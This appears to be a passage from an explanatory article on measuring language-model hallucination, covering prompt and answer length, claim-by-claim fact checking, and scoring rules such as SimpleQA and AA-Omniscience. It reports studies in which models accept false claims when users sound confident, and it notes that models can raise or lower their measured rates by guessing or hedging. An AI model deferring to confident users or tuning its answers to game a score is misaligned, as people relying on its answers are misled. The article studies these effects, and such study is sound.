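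When Du and colleagues padded prompts to 30,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B recited 970 of 1,000 general-knowledge problems perfectly, but its accuracy on them was 24.2% lower than with the short prompts. Failure to find the facts therefore cannot explain most of its errors. Accuracy also fell when the researchers excluded the padding from the model's internal calculations, and when they put the facts immediately before the question.

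They then replaced the essays with blank spaces, which should distract a model very little. With 30,000 spaces, accuracy on the general-knowledge questions fell by 1.0 point for GPT-4o, 3.9 for Gemini and 67.6 for Claude 3.5. Claude's resulting accuracy of 14.6% was below the 25% expected from random guessing among the four options, so it probably often failed to choose an option at all.

In one example, *x*₁ = 100, *x*₂ = *x*₁ and *x*₃ = *x*₂ + 46. With 25,000 spaces before the question, a model correctly worked out that *x*₂ was 100, then wrote that it did not have the value of *x*₂ and could not find *x*₃. This mistaken abstention lowers accuracy without adding a hallucination. These experiments are good evidence that length alone can cause errors, at least in models from 2024, but they did not measure how often models invent facts.

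In *Not All Needles Are Found*, Ebrahimzadeh and Salili (2026) inserted invented facts into Balzac's long series of novels, *La Comédie humaine*, and asked four models 30 questions about each version. In one experiment, they kept the facts together in a single paragraph and varied its position and the length of the text. In another, they used the longest text each model could take and distributed ten facts through it in nine patterns, such as evenly spaced or mostly near the middle.

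When the facts were in one paragraph, text length had little effect on how often the models invented answers. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed most. It invented answers to an average of 16.8% of questions about absent facts across all lengths, and to 22.0% at full length. The other three models' rates rose by 0.5 to 2.7 points. Claude and GPT-5-mini found fewer of the stated facts at full length, while Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2 still found 99%. The averages include the full-length results, so comparing the two understates the difference between full-length and short texts. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili shortened the novels by summarising them, which changed the writing as well as its length.

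The next table compares the two arrangements at full length, averaged over the positions of the paragraph and over the nine patterns.

| Model | Facts found, one paragraph | Facts found, scattered | Invented answers, one paragraph | Invented answers, scattered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 99% | 98% | 16% | 4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99% | 81% | 14% | 6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 89% | 72% | 27% | 30% |
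| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68% | 34% | 22% | 17% |

Scattering the facts without changing the prompt's length halved Claude's score and lowered Gemini's and GPT-5-mini's by 17 or 18 points. Yet three of the four models invented answers less often. The number of facts a model misses is therefore a poor predictor of how often it invents them.

In an extreme case, GPT-5-mini found all ten facts when they were spread evenly, but invented answers to 60% of the questions about absent facts. In one pattern that concentrated the facts near the middle, it found none and invented no answers, probably because it declined every question. A designer who looked only at the hallucination rate would have preferred the second result.

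Ebrahimzadeh and Salili attribute such failures to the scattering of facts, and calculate that a difference as large as ten out of ten versus none would arise by chance about once in 100,000 times. That calculation treats the ten answers as independent, but the model gave them all in one response to one prompt, so one error could have affected all ten. Scattering is also an unlikely cause for GPT-5-mini, since it found every fact when the facts were spread evenly. A more likely cause is the facts' position near the middle.

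Telling GPT-5-mini not to make things up reduced the share of facts it found, and the reduction was larger at full prompt length. Across all lengths, the share fell from 96.4% to 90.3%. At full length it fell from 89% to 72%, while invented answers fell from 27% to 10%. A designer who tested the instruction only on short prompts would underestimate how many correct answers are lost.

Eliav tested newer models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, on 2,000 to 512,000 tokens of invented facts. The models invented no answers to 5,760 questions about absent facts, across all models and lengths. They recalled stated facts almost perfectly up to about 64,000 to 128,000 tokens, after which accuracy fell sharply. Near each model's maximum prompt length, refusals rose from 0% to between 79% and 90%.

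Both Eliav and Roig used programs to generate the facts, so that method alone does not explain why one found no fabrication and the other found so much. The choice of models probably explains much of the difference, and prompt wording may explain some. Length alone can clearly make a model miss or misuse information. It seems to be a weaker cause of invented answers, except in some models given very long prompts, such as GLM 4.6 at 200,000 tokens.

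A prompt that nearly reaches one model's limit can be far below another's. In the Balzac experiment, 128,000 tokens was the most that DeepSeek V3.2 could take, but only about an eighth of Gemini 2.5 Flash's maximum. Eliav found that the effect of layout on accuracy depended more on how close a prompt came to the model's limit than on the number of tokens. At 128,000 tokens, changing only the layout shifted one model's accuracy by up to 48 points.

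## Limits on the length of the answer

An instruction such as "Be brief", or a cap on the answer's token count, can raise or lower the measured hallucination rate. A short answer contains fewer claims that could be false, but it leaves less room to express doubt or correct a mistake in the question.

Suppose someone asks who designed the dome of Marrowby's first public library, which had no dome. A model that writes a paragraph can point out that there was no dome, though it may then get other details of the building wrong. A model told to answer in three words may give a name, and any name would be a hallucination.

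An instruction to be brief shortens some models' answers more than others'. In *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026), the same instruction shortened large models' answers by 60% and small models' by 15%. This difference can change the measured gap between two models. A hard cap on length applies equally to every model, but it can cut off a correction or caveat at the end of an answer.

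### Errors per claim and errors per answer

Suppose each claim a model makes has a 2% chance of being false, regardless of whether its other claims are true. The chance that an answer with *n* claims contains at least one error is then 1 − 0.98ⁿ.

| Claims in the answer | Chance of at least one error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 5 | 10% |
| 10 | 18% |
| 30 | 45% |
| 100 | 87% |

The model's error rate per claim is 2% in every row, but its error rate per answer depends on how much it writes. Someone who plans to publish a whole biography needs to know the rate per answer, while the rate per claim is more useful to someone looking for a single date.

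Errors often cluster within an answer, because a model that knows little about a subject tends to get several facts about it wrong. At an error rate of 2% per claim, 1,000 answers with 30 claims each contain 600 errors. If every answer with errors had exactly three, only 200 answers (20%) would contain any, compared with 45% if errors were independent.

OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* gives both kinds of rate for real ChatGPT requests with web browsing switched on. The table shows these figures.

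| Model | Incorrect claims | Answers with a major incorrect claim | Correct claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| GPT-5 main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

The formula predicts at least one error in about 29% of GPT-5 Thinking's answers. The published rate is much lower, at 4.8%, partly because it counts only major errors. Clustering may lower it further. o3 made slightly fewer errors per claim than GPT-4o, but more of its answers contained a major error. It also made about one more claim per answer, which may explain the difference.

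### How long answers are split and checked

A long answer usually mixes true and false statements, so most tests grade it claim by claim. A language model splits the text into short statements that each contain one piece of information. For example, Bang and colleagues split a sentence about the flag of the Japanese Empress into three claims: the flag features a chrysanthemum, has a white background and is square. Their system then finds relevant Wikipedia pages and picks the five passages most similar to each claim. The same model that split the text checks whether those passages support the claim.

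The error rate depends on how finely the system splits the text. In the sentence "The library, a brick building on Mill Street, opened in 1919", only the year is wrong. The error rate is 100% if the system treats the sentence as a single claim, but one-third if it splits the sentence into separate claims about the material, the street and the year.

Claims can also lose their meaning when a system separates them. Nobody can check "The film was directed by Taylor Hackford" without knowing which film, so some systems rewrite each claim to make sense on its own. Other systems have trouble with text that nobody could prove true or false. A biography may say that a judge's tenure "is noted for his commitment to justice", which is closer to praise than to fact. In *VERISCORE*, Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) criticise earlier methods for treating every claim as verifiable, and propose one for answers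 that mix verifiable and unverifiable claims.

The reference source also matters. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared three automatic checkers with human judgements of 786 claims from biographies. FActScore checks claims against a single Wikipedia page. SAFE runs several Google searches per claim. BAFE, the paper's own method, starts with a Wikipedia page and runs one Google search if the page does not support the claim.

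| Checker | Agreement with people | Cost per answer | Time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 70.0% | $0.02 | 0.7 minutes |
| SAFE | 84.5% | $0.49 | 28.7 minutes |
| BAFE | 89.3% | $0.07 | 7.2 minutes |

FActScore does badly here largely because it marks true claims as unsupported. In a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty, it rejected the correct statement that Taylor Hackford directed *The Devil's Advocate*, because that fact appears on the film's page and not on Flaherty's. FActScore was at a disadvantage because it could check only one page, while the human raters could use the whole internet. But someone who reads its error rate as the share of false claims is counting true claims missing from that page as false, and would often overestimate how much the model invents.

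Another weakness of a rate per claim is that a model can improve it by writing less. To discourage this, Bang and colleagues also calculate recall, which is the number of supported claims divided by 32, capped at 100%. They combine it with precision, the share of claims that are supported, in an average that stays low if either score is low. An answer with eight claims, all supported, has a precision of 100% but a recall of 25%, for a combined score of 40%. An answer with 40 claims, 32 of them supported, scores 89%.

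In their results, Claude 3 Haiku had the second-highest precision of 13 models but the second-lowest recall, and came fifth on the combined score. The number 32 is a judgement about how many facts a good answer should contain. If a question needs only eight facts, the combined score would penalise a model for answering it well.

### Asking for more words

Zhao and colleagues used BAFE to test whether longer answers are less accurate claim by claim. They asked GPT-4o for biographies of 183 people and descriptions of 140 other subjects, such as the Hendra virus. The requests differed only in the answer length they specified, which ranged from around 100 to 500 words.

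The share of unsupported claims in the biographies rose from 5.5% at 100 words to 7.8% at 200 and 9.5% at 500. For the other subjects, it rose from 1.9% to 3.1%. Longer answers also had more claims. If a 100-word biography contains 12 claims and a 500-word one contains 60, and errors are independent, about half of the short biographies and nearly all of the long ones would have at least one unsupported claim.

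The team tested three explanations. One is that an early mistake leads to later ones. To check this, they changed a fact in the first sentence of each biography, for instance by giving Harrison Ford the wrong date of birth, and had GPT-4o continue from there. In the text that followed, 91.2% of claims were supported, compared with 90.8% after the original sentence. Errors tended to occur next to each other, but the correlation was weak (about 0.1) and disappeared beyond neighbouring claims. Changing the person's profession would have been a stronger test, because little in the later sentences depends on a date of birth.

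Zhao and colleagues tested another explanation, that a model becomes less accurate simply because it has already written a lot, and found little support for it. They had GPT-4o write a section on a person's early life or personal life, then a 200-word section on the person's career. Lengthening the first section from roughly 100 to 400 words or more changed the accuracy of the career section by no more than 0.3 percentage points.

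The third explanation is that the model states its most reliable facts first and then runs out of them. The researchers compared 400 words on one part of a person's life with 400 words divided equally between two parts. Dividing the words raised the share of supported claims by 2.3 to 2.9 percentage points. This is good evidence that the amount written about each topic matters more than the total. The result fits the third explanation, but the experiment did not measure GPT-4o's knowledge.

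The checker, BAFE, may account for part of the decline. It disagreed with people on nearly 11% of claims, which is more than the error rate it measured at any length. BAFE counts a true claim as an error if a single search fails to find it, and this may happen more often in long answers, which probably contain more obscure facts. The trend would still be real if BAFE's mistakes were equally common in short and long answers.

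A cap on length could therefore lower the error rate per claim as well as per answer. In the unaltered biographies, 97.1% of the claims in the first sentence were supported, so a cap that kept only the opening would keep the most reliable part.

### Long and short answers about images

Towards the end of a long answer, models that describe pictures also more often mention objects that are not in the picture. Zheng, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses*, asked whether length itself is the cause. They used 500 photographs and three models: LLaVA 1.5, Qwen VL Chat and MiniGPT-4.

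The researchers gave the model less to describe without setting the length of its answers. In one experiment, they cropped each picture to about a third of its area. In another, they added two sentences describing the picture to the prompt and asked the model for other details. Both times, the invented objects appeared earlier in the answer. Adding more sentences of description moved them earlier still.

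Zheng and colleagues conclude that the context causes the errors because the model adds guesses to complete its description without repeating itself. This is compatible with Zhao and colleagues' rejection of "long context" as a cause, since Zhao's team varied how much text came before the part they graded, while Zheng's team varied how much was left to say. Both results suggest that models start to invent details when they run short of reliable material, which is more likely when a long answer is required.

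The evidence from images is less direct. The study measured position as a fraction of the answer's length, so it shows where in the answer the invented objects appeared, but not how many more there would be if the prompt requested 200 words instead of 50. The models it tested are also small and old.

Gautam, Riegler and Halvorsen (2025), in *HEDGE*, did vary the requested length on the same items. They put 451 questions about radiology images and 500 about endoscopy images to three models, using four prompts:

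- a label only, such as "yes" or the name of a finding
- a short clinical phrase
- a single sentence
- an answer "as concisely as possible", with no fixed form

They tested hallucination detectors, so they report how well the detectors separated hallucinated answers from sound ones, not how often the models hallucinated at each length. Their score is the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen hallucinated answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen sound one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

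In this study, single sentences were the hardest to judge overall. One detector, which measures how much repeated answers differ in meaning, scored 0.71 on Qwen2.5-VL's one-sentence answers about radiology images and 0.76 to 0.78 on its other answers. But for Med-Gemma's answers about endoscopy images, the same detector scored 0.66 on single sentences and only 0.52 on labels. All four prompts ask for short answers, so the study cannot show what happens when a model writes several paragraphs.

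### When brevity makes answers worse

The requests in Zhao's experiment contained no mistakes for the model to correct. *Phare* (Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues, 2025) tested brevity on questions that often contained them. Phare is a test suite in English, French and Spanish from Giskard, a company that sells AI testing tools.

The team based its ordinary factual questions on Wikipedia and on newspapers such as *The New York Times*, *Le Monde* and *El País*. It based its misinformation questions on satirical sites, including *The Onion*, *Le Gorafi* and *El Mundo Today*, and on ironic or misleading forum posts. A language model drafted the questions and people reviewed them. One question is which country plans to send elite units to protect French institutions if the Rassemblement National party wins the elections. In the example answer, a model names Italy and describes a nonexistent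 confidential agreement between the French and Italian governments.

Each question came with one of four neutral or four concise prompts. The neutral ones either had no system prompt or only told the model to answer the user's questions. The concise ones asked for an answer that was brief, short, concise or "in a few words". Three judge models (GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) graded each answer by majority vote.

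Le Jeune and colleagues tested 17 models on 876 misinformation prompts, about half of them concise. The concise prompts significantly lowered the scores of 11 models, by up to 20%.

A separate experiment varied how confident the user sounded. It used 580 false or unproven claims about subjects such as conspiracy theories, alternative medicine and UFO sightings, introduced with doubt ("Could it be true that..."), some confidence ("Many people seem to agree that...") or certainty ("I firmly believe that..."). Ten models were significantly less likely to reject the claims when the user sounded confident, by up to 15%. The table shows which models each change affected.

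| | Concise prompts had a significant effect | No significant effect of concise prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Confident tone had a significant effect | GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok 2, Mistral Large, Mistral Small 3.1, DeepSeek V3 (March 2025) | GPT-4o mini, Gemma 3, Qwen 2.5 Max, DeepSeek V3 (original) |
| No significant effect of tone | Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 405B, Llama 4 Maverick | Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.3 70B |

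All three Claude models held up when the user sounded confident but did worse when told to be concise, while Qwen 2.5 Max showed the opposite pattern.

*Good answers are not necessarily factual answers* (Dora, 2025), Giskard's announcement of the results, attributes the effect of concise prompts to a lack of room, since a good rebuttal has to identify the false assumption and explain it. This is plausible for complicated claims, but a simple claim can be rebutted in four words ("No such plan exists"), and the judges also accepted a statement that the model had not heard of the event.

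The wording of the prompts could also explain the drop. In English, three of the four concise prompts included the phrase "must answer", compared with one of the four neutral prompts. This phrase may push a model to supply an answer of the expected kind. Similarly, GPT-5-mini made far more errors when researchers asked for its best guess. Adding "must answer" to all the prompts, or removing it from all of them, would show how much of the drop is due to brevity.

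Judge models can also grade answers higher for being long, which would make concise ones look worse than they are. The team checked for this by reading 50 graded answers to concise prompts and 50 to neutral prompts, and found three grading mistakes in each group. This result rules out a large bias but not one of a few percentage points.

The score also differs from a usual hallucination rate because a model could pass some questions with a false answer. These are sensible questions with a satirical answer, such as one about the second most common cause of death in the United States, for which the joke answer is yoga. A model passed such a question if it did not repeat the joke.

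Le Jeune and colleagues showed the effect of brevity only on the questions drawn from satire and misleading posts. The effect may not apply to the 679 ordinary questions from Wikipedia and the news. Someone who asks when Marrowby's library opened needs only "1911", and a longer answer would mainly add claims that could be wrong.

The effect of a brevity instruction on a whole test therefore depends on the mix of questions. Suppose the instruction lowers the share of wrong answers from 10% to 6% on ordinary questions but raises it from 30% to 50% on questions with a false premise. The overall rate falls if fewer than one question in six has a false premise and rises if more do. Two designers using different mixes could test the same model with the same instruction and reach opposite conclusions about whether brevity causes hallucination.

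The 17 models date from 2024 and early 2025, and none was a reasoning model (one that works through a problem before answering). Le Jeune and colleagues expected such models to fail in different ways. *Phare LLM benchmark V2* (Berenstein, 2025) describes a second version that includes them. Giskard has published about 2,800 of the suite's hallucination samples, so other researchers can repeat the brevity experiment on newer models. It keeps about 6,000 other samples private.

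### Do short answers predict long ones?

Bang and colleagues tested 13 models on short factual questions and on questions that call for long answers, both drawn from Wikipedia. Ranking the models by error rate on short answers and by error rate per claim on long ones gives a correlation of about 0.62, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship. Short questions, which are easy to grade, were therefore a useful guide to accuracy in long answers, but an unreliable way to choose between two models.

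Llama 3.1 405B had the lowest error rate on attempted short questions, at 26.8%, compared with 45.2% for GPT-4o. On long answers, GPT-4o came first, with 71.0% of its claims supported, and Llama came fourth, with 56.9%. Abstention probably explains some of this change in ranking. Llama declined 57% of the short questions but only 9% of the long ones, so it could avoid many short questions it was likely to get wrong, while GPT-4o declined few of either. The long test also left out the more obscure half of the Wikipedia pages, so the results do not isolate the effect of answer length.

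*The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025) made a closer comparison by testing the same facts in short and long answers. It covered 600 topics, half popular and half obscure, with five questions on each. Each of 16 models answered all 3,000 questions separately, in one sentence each, and also answered the five questions on each topic together in one longer response.

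For 73% to 78% of the facts, a model was either right in both the short and the long answer or wrong in both. If a model got 45% of the short answers and 40% of the long ones right, and the two were unrelated, the results would match only 51% of the time. So whether a model gets a fact right in a short answer helps predict whether it will get the same fact right in a longer one. Most of the matches were facts that the model got wrong in both forms, though, so the agreement is better evidence of shared gaps in knowledge than of reliable recall. When the results differed, the short answer was usually the correct one.

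Within the longer responses, accuracy fell from 51.3% for the first fact requested to 30.1% for the fifth. Some of this fall may come from the questions, because OpenAI's o3-mini-high wrote the five for each topic and may have tended to start with the best-known fact. Comparing accuracy on the first and fifth facts when they are asked separately would show how much of the fall comes from the longer answer.

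Correct and incorrect answers also came in runs. After three errors in a row, a model got the next fact right 24% of the time, compared with 45% when the previous answer was not an error. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues interpret this as errors leading to more errors, but a model with little knowledge of a topic would produce the same pattern even if no error caused the next. Zhao's experiment with altered first sentences is better evidence on whether errors cause later ones, and it found almost no lasting effect. All 16 models in the five-question study have 12 billion parameters or fewer, so its figures may not apply to the much larger models behind popular chatbots.

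## How answers are graded and errors counted

Calculating a hallucination rate requires deciding which answers are wrong and what to divide the number of errors by. Either decision can change which model looks best, even if every answer stays the same. SimpleQA is a good example, because OpenAI published the grading instructions and the results for eight models. Its error rates are high because annotators selected difficult questions.

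### Correct, incorrect and not attempted

A judge model gives each SimpleQA response one of three grades. Wei and colleagues count a response as correct if it contains the whole reference answer and nothing that contradicts it. A response that contradicts the reference answer is incorrect, and one that neither gives the full answer nor contradicts it is "not attempted". For a question about which Dutch player scored in open play against Argentina at the 2022 men's World Cup, "Wout Weghorst" is correct, but "Virgil van Dijk" or a response that names both players is incorrect. Advice to look the match up online counts as not attempted.

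A wrong answer is graded incorrect even if it expresses doubt. The grading instructions use the names of Barack Obama's children, Malia and Sasha, as an example. A response that gives both names but expresses uncertainty is correct, while one that suggests a child may be called James and recommends checking is incorrect. "Malia" alone is also incorrect because it is incomplete, but it counts as not attempted if the response states that the other name is unknown.

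If the reference answer is 120,000 citations, the grader should accept 115,000 and reject 100,000, but count the vaguer "around 100,000" as not attempted. A model could therefore lower its measured error rate by adding "around" to its guesses, even if the guesses were no more accurate.

### Three error rates from the same answers

Suppose a model is given *N* questions, answers *C* correctly and *I* incorrectly, and declines the rest. A test designer can divide the incorrect answers by all the questions (*I*/*N*), by the questions the model attempted (*I*/(*C* + *I*)), or by the missed questions, meaning those it answered incorrectly or declined (*I*/(*N* − *C*)). The table gives all three rates for five of the models that Wei and colleagues tested in 2024.

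| Model | Correct | Not attempted | Errors over all questions | Errors over attempted questions | Errors over missed questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 5.1% | 75.3% | 19.6% | 79.4% | 20.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 23.5% | 39.6% | 36.9% | 61.1% | 48.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9% | 35.0% | 36.1% | 55.5% | 50.8% |
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 1.0% | 60.8% | 61.4% | 98.4% |
| o1-preview | 42.7% | 9.2% | 48.1% | 53.0% | 83.9% |

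Claude 3 Haiku has the lowest error rate of the five models over all questions and over missed questions, but the highest over attempted questions. It declined three-quarters of the questions, which kept its errors down, but about four in five of the answers it gave were wrong. Over attempted questions, o1-preview has the lowest error rate.

Each rate has a different use. Someone about to rely on an answer needs the rate over attempted questions, because it gives the chance that the answer is wrong. A company that expects a fixed number of questions a day can use the rate over all questions to estimate how many false answers its customers will receive. The rate over missed questions shows how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining when it fails to produce the right one. GPT-4o almost always gave a wrong answer in those cases, while Haiku usually declined.

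A model's rate over missed questions can rise even when it answers more questions correctly and gives no more wrong answers. Suppose a model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly and 20 wrongly, and declines 30. Its rate over missed questions is 20/50, or 40%. If it then correctly answers 20 of the questions it used to decline, it still gives 20 wrong answers, but its rate rises to 20/30, or 67%. Similarly, in the table, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave fewer wrong answers than Claude 3 Opus but has a higher rate over missed questions, because it missed fewer questions.

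### What each score rewards

Developers want their models to score well on published tests, so a scoring rule can affect how they train those models. Under plain accuracy, the share of all questions answered correctly, a guess can raise the score but can't lower it. A model that knows nothing about someone's birthday has about a 1 in 365 chance of guessing it. If it guesses 1,000 such birthdays, it will average about 3 right answers and 997 wrong ones, which gives it a higher accuracy than declining them all.

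Wei and colleagues also report an F-score, which combines accuracy over all questions with accuracy over attempted ones. It is their harmonic mean, a kind of average that stays close to the lower of the two. If *A* is the number of questions attempted, the formula simplifies to

*F* = 2*C*/(*N* + *A*).

Suppose the model replaces one abstention with a guess that has a chance *q* of being right. The expected score becomes 2(*C* + *q*)/(*N* + *A* + 1), which is an improvement if *q* is greater than *C*/(*N* + *A*), or *F*/2. Wei and colleagues prove the weaker result that a guess helps whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong. Because *F* cannot exceed 100%, the *F*/2 threshold is never above 50%, and it is much lower for models with low scores.

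Claude 3 Haiku's F-score was 8.2%, so any guess with more than a 4.1% chance of being right would have raised it. If the model had guessed on every question it declined and got 5% of those guesses right, its F-score would have risen to 8.9%, and the share of all questions it answered wrongly would have risen from 19.6% to 91.1%.

Wei and colleagues suggest an alternative that avoids this problem. A correct answer earns one point, an abstention earns nothing and an error costs *p* points. A guess with a chance *q* of being right then has an expected score of *q* − *p*(1 − *q*), which is positive only if

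*q* > *p*/(1 + *p*).

With a penalty of one point for a wrong answer, the model should answer only if it is more than 50% sure. With a penalty of nine points, it should answer only if it is more than 90% sure. The threshold doesn't depend on how well the model does on the rest of the test.

The size of the penalty for wrong answers can change which model ranks higher. On the SimpleQA figures, o1-preview scores higher than Claude 3 Haiku if the penalty is below about 1.3 points, and lower if it is above. At a penalty of one point, all eight models in the study score below zero, so a program that declined every question would have beaten them all. That comparison is a little unfair because the models had not been told that they would lose points for errors.

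GPT-5-mini's SimpleQA results, with and without a request for its best guess, show how much these measures can differ. The first row gives the accuracy Kalai and colleagues measured, and the other rows are calculated from their counts of right, wrong and declined answers.

| Measure | No instruction about guessing | Asked for its best guess |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 16.0% | 21.8% |
| F-score | 23.4% | 22.0% |
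| Score with a one-point penalty, per 100 questions | −4.8 | −54.9 |
| Errors over all questions | 20.8% | 76.7% |
| Errors over attempted questions | 56.5% | 77.9% |
| Errors over missed questions | 24.8% | 98.1% |

The guessing version does better on accuracy, while the cautious one does much better on the penalty score. The F-score fell slightly, as expected from its formula, because only about 9% of the extra answers were right, below the threshold of about 12% (half of 23.4%).

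Error rates used alone have the opposite weakness, because a model can improve them by declining to answer. An extra answer lowers the rate over attempted questions only if it is more likely to be right than the model's average answer, so a model could get a perfect rate by answering one question correctly and declining the rest. An extra answer never lowers the rate over all questions or the rate over missed questions, and it can raise the latter even when it is right. A report that gives any of these rates therefore also needs to give the accuracy or the share of questions declined.

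### Stating the threshold in the question

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that scoring rules help explain why hallucination persists. They compare models to students who bluff in an exam that gives no marks for a blank. If a test marks answers only as right or wrong, abstaining scores zero, while at least one possible answer has some chance of being right. The best guess therefore has a higher expected score than abstaining, however uncertain the model is.

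"Why Language Models Hallucinate" reviews ten popular tests of abilities such as mathematics, science and programming. Nine grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has a judge model score responses from 1 to 10, but its scoring guide suggests that an admission of ignorance may score lower than a fair answer containing a hallucination.

Kalai and colleagues propose adding a confidence threshold *t* to the instructions for each question. The model should answer only if it is more than *t* confident. A correct answer scores one point, "I don't know" scores zero and an error loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points.

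| Stated threshold | Penalty for an error |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0 |
| 50% | 1 |
| 75% | 3 |
| 90% | 9 |

This is the penalty rule from the previous section, but here the penalty is calculated from the threshold. The paper gives a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but its formula gives 3. A penalty of 2 corresponds to a threshold of about 67%.

Several Indian entrance exams, earlier versions of the American SAT and some hallucination tests have penalised wrong answers. The proposal differs from most earlier tests in telling the model what the penalty is. It would also apply to established tests such as SWE-bench, which checks whether a model's changes to software work. Kalai and colleagues think adding more specialised hallucination tests would achieve little while the best-known tests still reward guessing.

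One objection is that any threshold is arbitrary, since a wrong dose of medicine does more harm than a wrong answer in a pub quiz, and a general test cannot reflect both. Kalai and colleagues accept that the ideal penalty would depend on the harm, but consider this impractical because harm varies with the problem, the application and the user. They reply that even an arbitrary threshold can be fair if it is stated, since every model can adapt to it. If the penalty is unstated, a model can lose points simply because its developer assumed a different one. This is a good answer to the complaint about fairness, but it leaves open which threshold a ranking should use.

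The model also has to judge how likely it is to be right, which is difficult. Wei and colleagues measured this ability in four OpenAI models in two ways. First, they asked for a best guess and a percentage for confidence. Answers given with higher confidence were more often right, but all the models overstated their confidence. Second, they asked each question 100 times and recorded how often the most common answer appeared. Accuracy rose with this frequency, and for o1-preview the two were roughly equal.

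An overconfident model that tried to follow a 75% threshold would answer too many questions and lose points. Kalai and colleagues would consider this result useful, because the test is meant to show whether a model's decisions to answer match its chance of being right. They call this match behavioural calibration. A designer can check it by asking the same questions with several thresholds. At a 90% threshold, for example, no more than about 10% of the attempted answers should be wrong. The model doesn't have to state a percentage, which would sound strange in ordinary conversation.

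Good behaviour under a stated threshold may not carry over to ordinary use, where people rarely tell a chatbot how confident it should be before it answers. A developer could train a model to be careful when a prompt mentions penalties but not stop it from guessing at other times. GPT-5-mini changed its behaviour greatly when researchers described the scoring, which suggests that models can respond to such instructions. That result is also a reason to include a condition with no threshold, to show what the model does by default.

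Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that "correct", "incorrect" and "I don't know" are crude categories. Under them, a slightly wrong date counts the same as an invented court case, and a useful partial answer or a clarifying question earns no credit. For open-ended requests such as a biography, the researchers suggest counting an answer with any falsehood as an error, but add that it would be natural to consider how many errors it contains.

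### AA-Omniscience

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, penalizes wrong answers in its AA-Omniscience test, released in November 2025. The test is closed-book. The company prompts models to give only the answer and tells them that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer.

A judge model uses SimpleQA's three grades and adds a fourth, "partially correct", for an accurate answer with the wrong level of detail. One question asks for the heat content of a type of coal product to one decimal place. The right answer is 24.8, and "25" is partially correct. Artificial Analysis then calculates three figures, where *P* is the number of partially correct answers and *D* the number declined:

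- accuracy = *C*/*N*
- hallucination rate = *I*/(*P* + *I* + *D*)
- Omniscience Index = 100 × (*C* − *I*)/*N*

The hallucination rate is calculated over missed questions, which include those with partially correct answers. The index subtracts one point for each wrong answer, so answering raises the expected score only if the answer is more than 50% likely to be right. The prompt does not include this threshold. A model that declines whenever it is less than 90% sure is following the instruction reasonably, but it misses out on points. On 100 questions where its answers would each have a 70% chance of being right, it scores zero, while a model that answers them all can expect 70 right answers and 30 wrong ones, for a net gain of 40 points.

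The table shows four models from the original study. Figures marked "about" are calculated from the rounded figures in the paper.

| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Errors over all questions | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | about 49% | about 31% | 4.8 |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | about 39% | about 0 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 81% | about 49% | about −10 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | about 22% | about −6 |

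GPT-5 and Grok 4 had the highest accuracy of the 36 models tested, but Claude 4.1 Opus had the best index because it gave fewer wrong answers. Claude 4.5 Haiku had a much lower hallucination rate than the other three, but about 58% of the answers it gave were wrong, compared with about 46% for Claude 4.1 Opus, excluding partially correct answers.

Only three models scored above zero, so a program that declined every question would have come fourth. Artificial Analysis acknowledges this limitation but notes that no model did so, and that even the most cautious one attempted 42% of the questions. The company suggests deducting only half a point for an error. A program that declined everything would still score zero, but more models would beat it, and the confidence needed to justify an answer would fall from 50% to 33%. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm a wrong answer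 does.

### High accuracy with a high hallucination rate

A model can answer most questions correctly and still have a hallucination rate above 70%. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.1 had an accuracy of 67.2% and a hallucination rate of 72.6%. The two figures add up to more than 100%, so they can't both be shares of the same questions.

Out of 1,000 questions, the model answered 672 correctly and missed 328. The hallucination rate of 72.6% applies only to those 328, so 238 answers were wrong. The model attempted 934 questions and declined 66, which leaves about 24 partially correct answers. Wrong answers made up about 24% of all the questions and about 25% of those the model attempted.

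The previous model, Claude Fable 5, had an accuracy of 65.4% and a hallucination rate of 63.6%, or 654 right and 220 wrong answers per 1,000 questions. The newer model gave about 18 more right answers and 18 more wrong ones. These changes cancelled out in the index, which was about 43 for both models. Depending on the measure used, a report could accurately say that the new model knows more, hallucinates more or is just as reliable as before.

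Other models show the same pattern. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*, Claude Opus 5 scored 7 points higher than Opus 4.8 on AA-Omniscience, but its hallucination rate rose 14 points to 50% because it answers more often when it is uncertain. The extra answers raise the hallucination rate if any of them are wrong, but they also raise the AA-Omniscience score if more than half are right.

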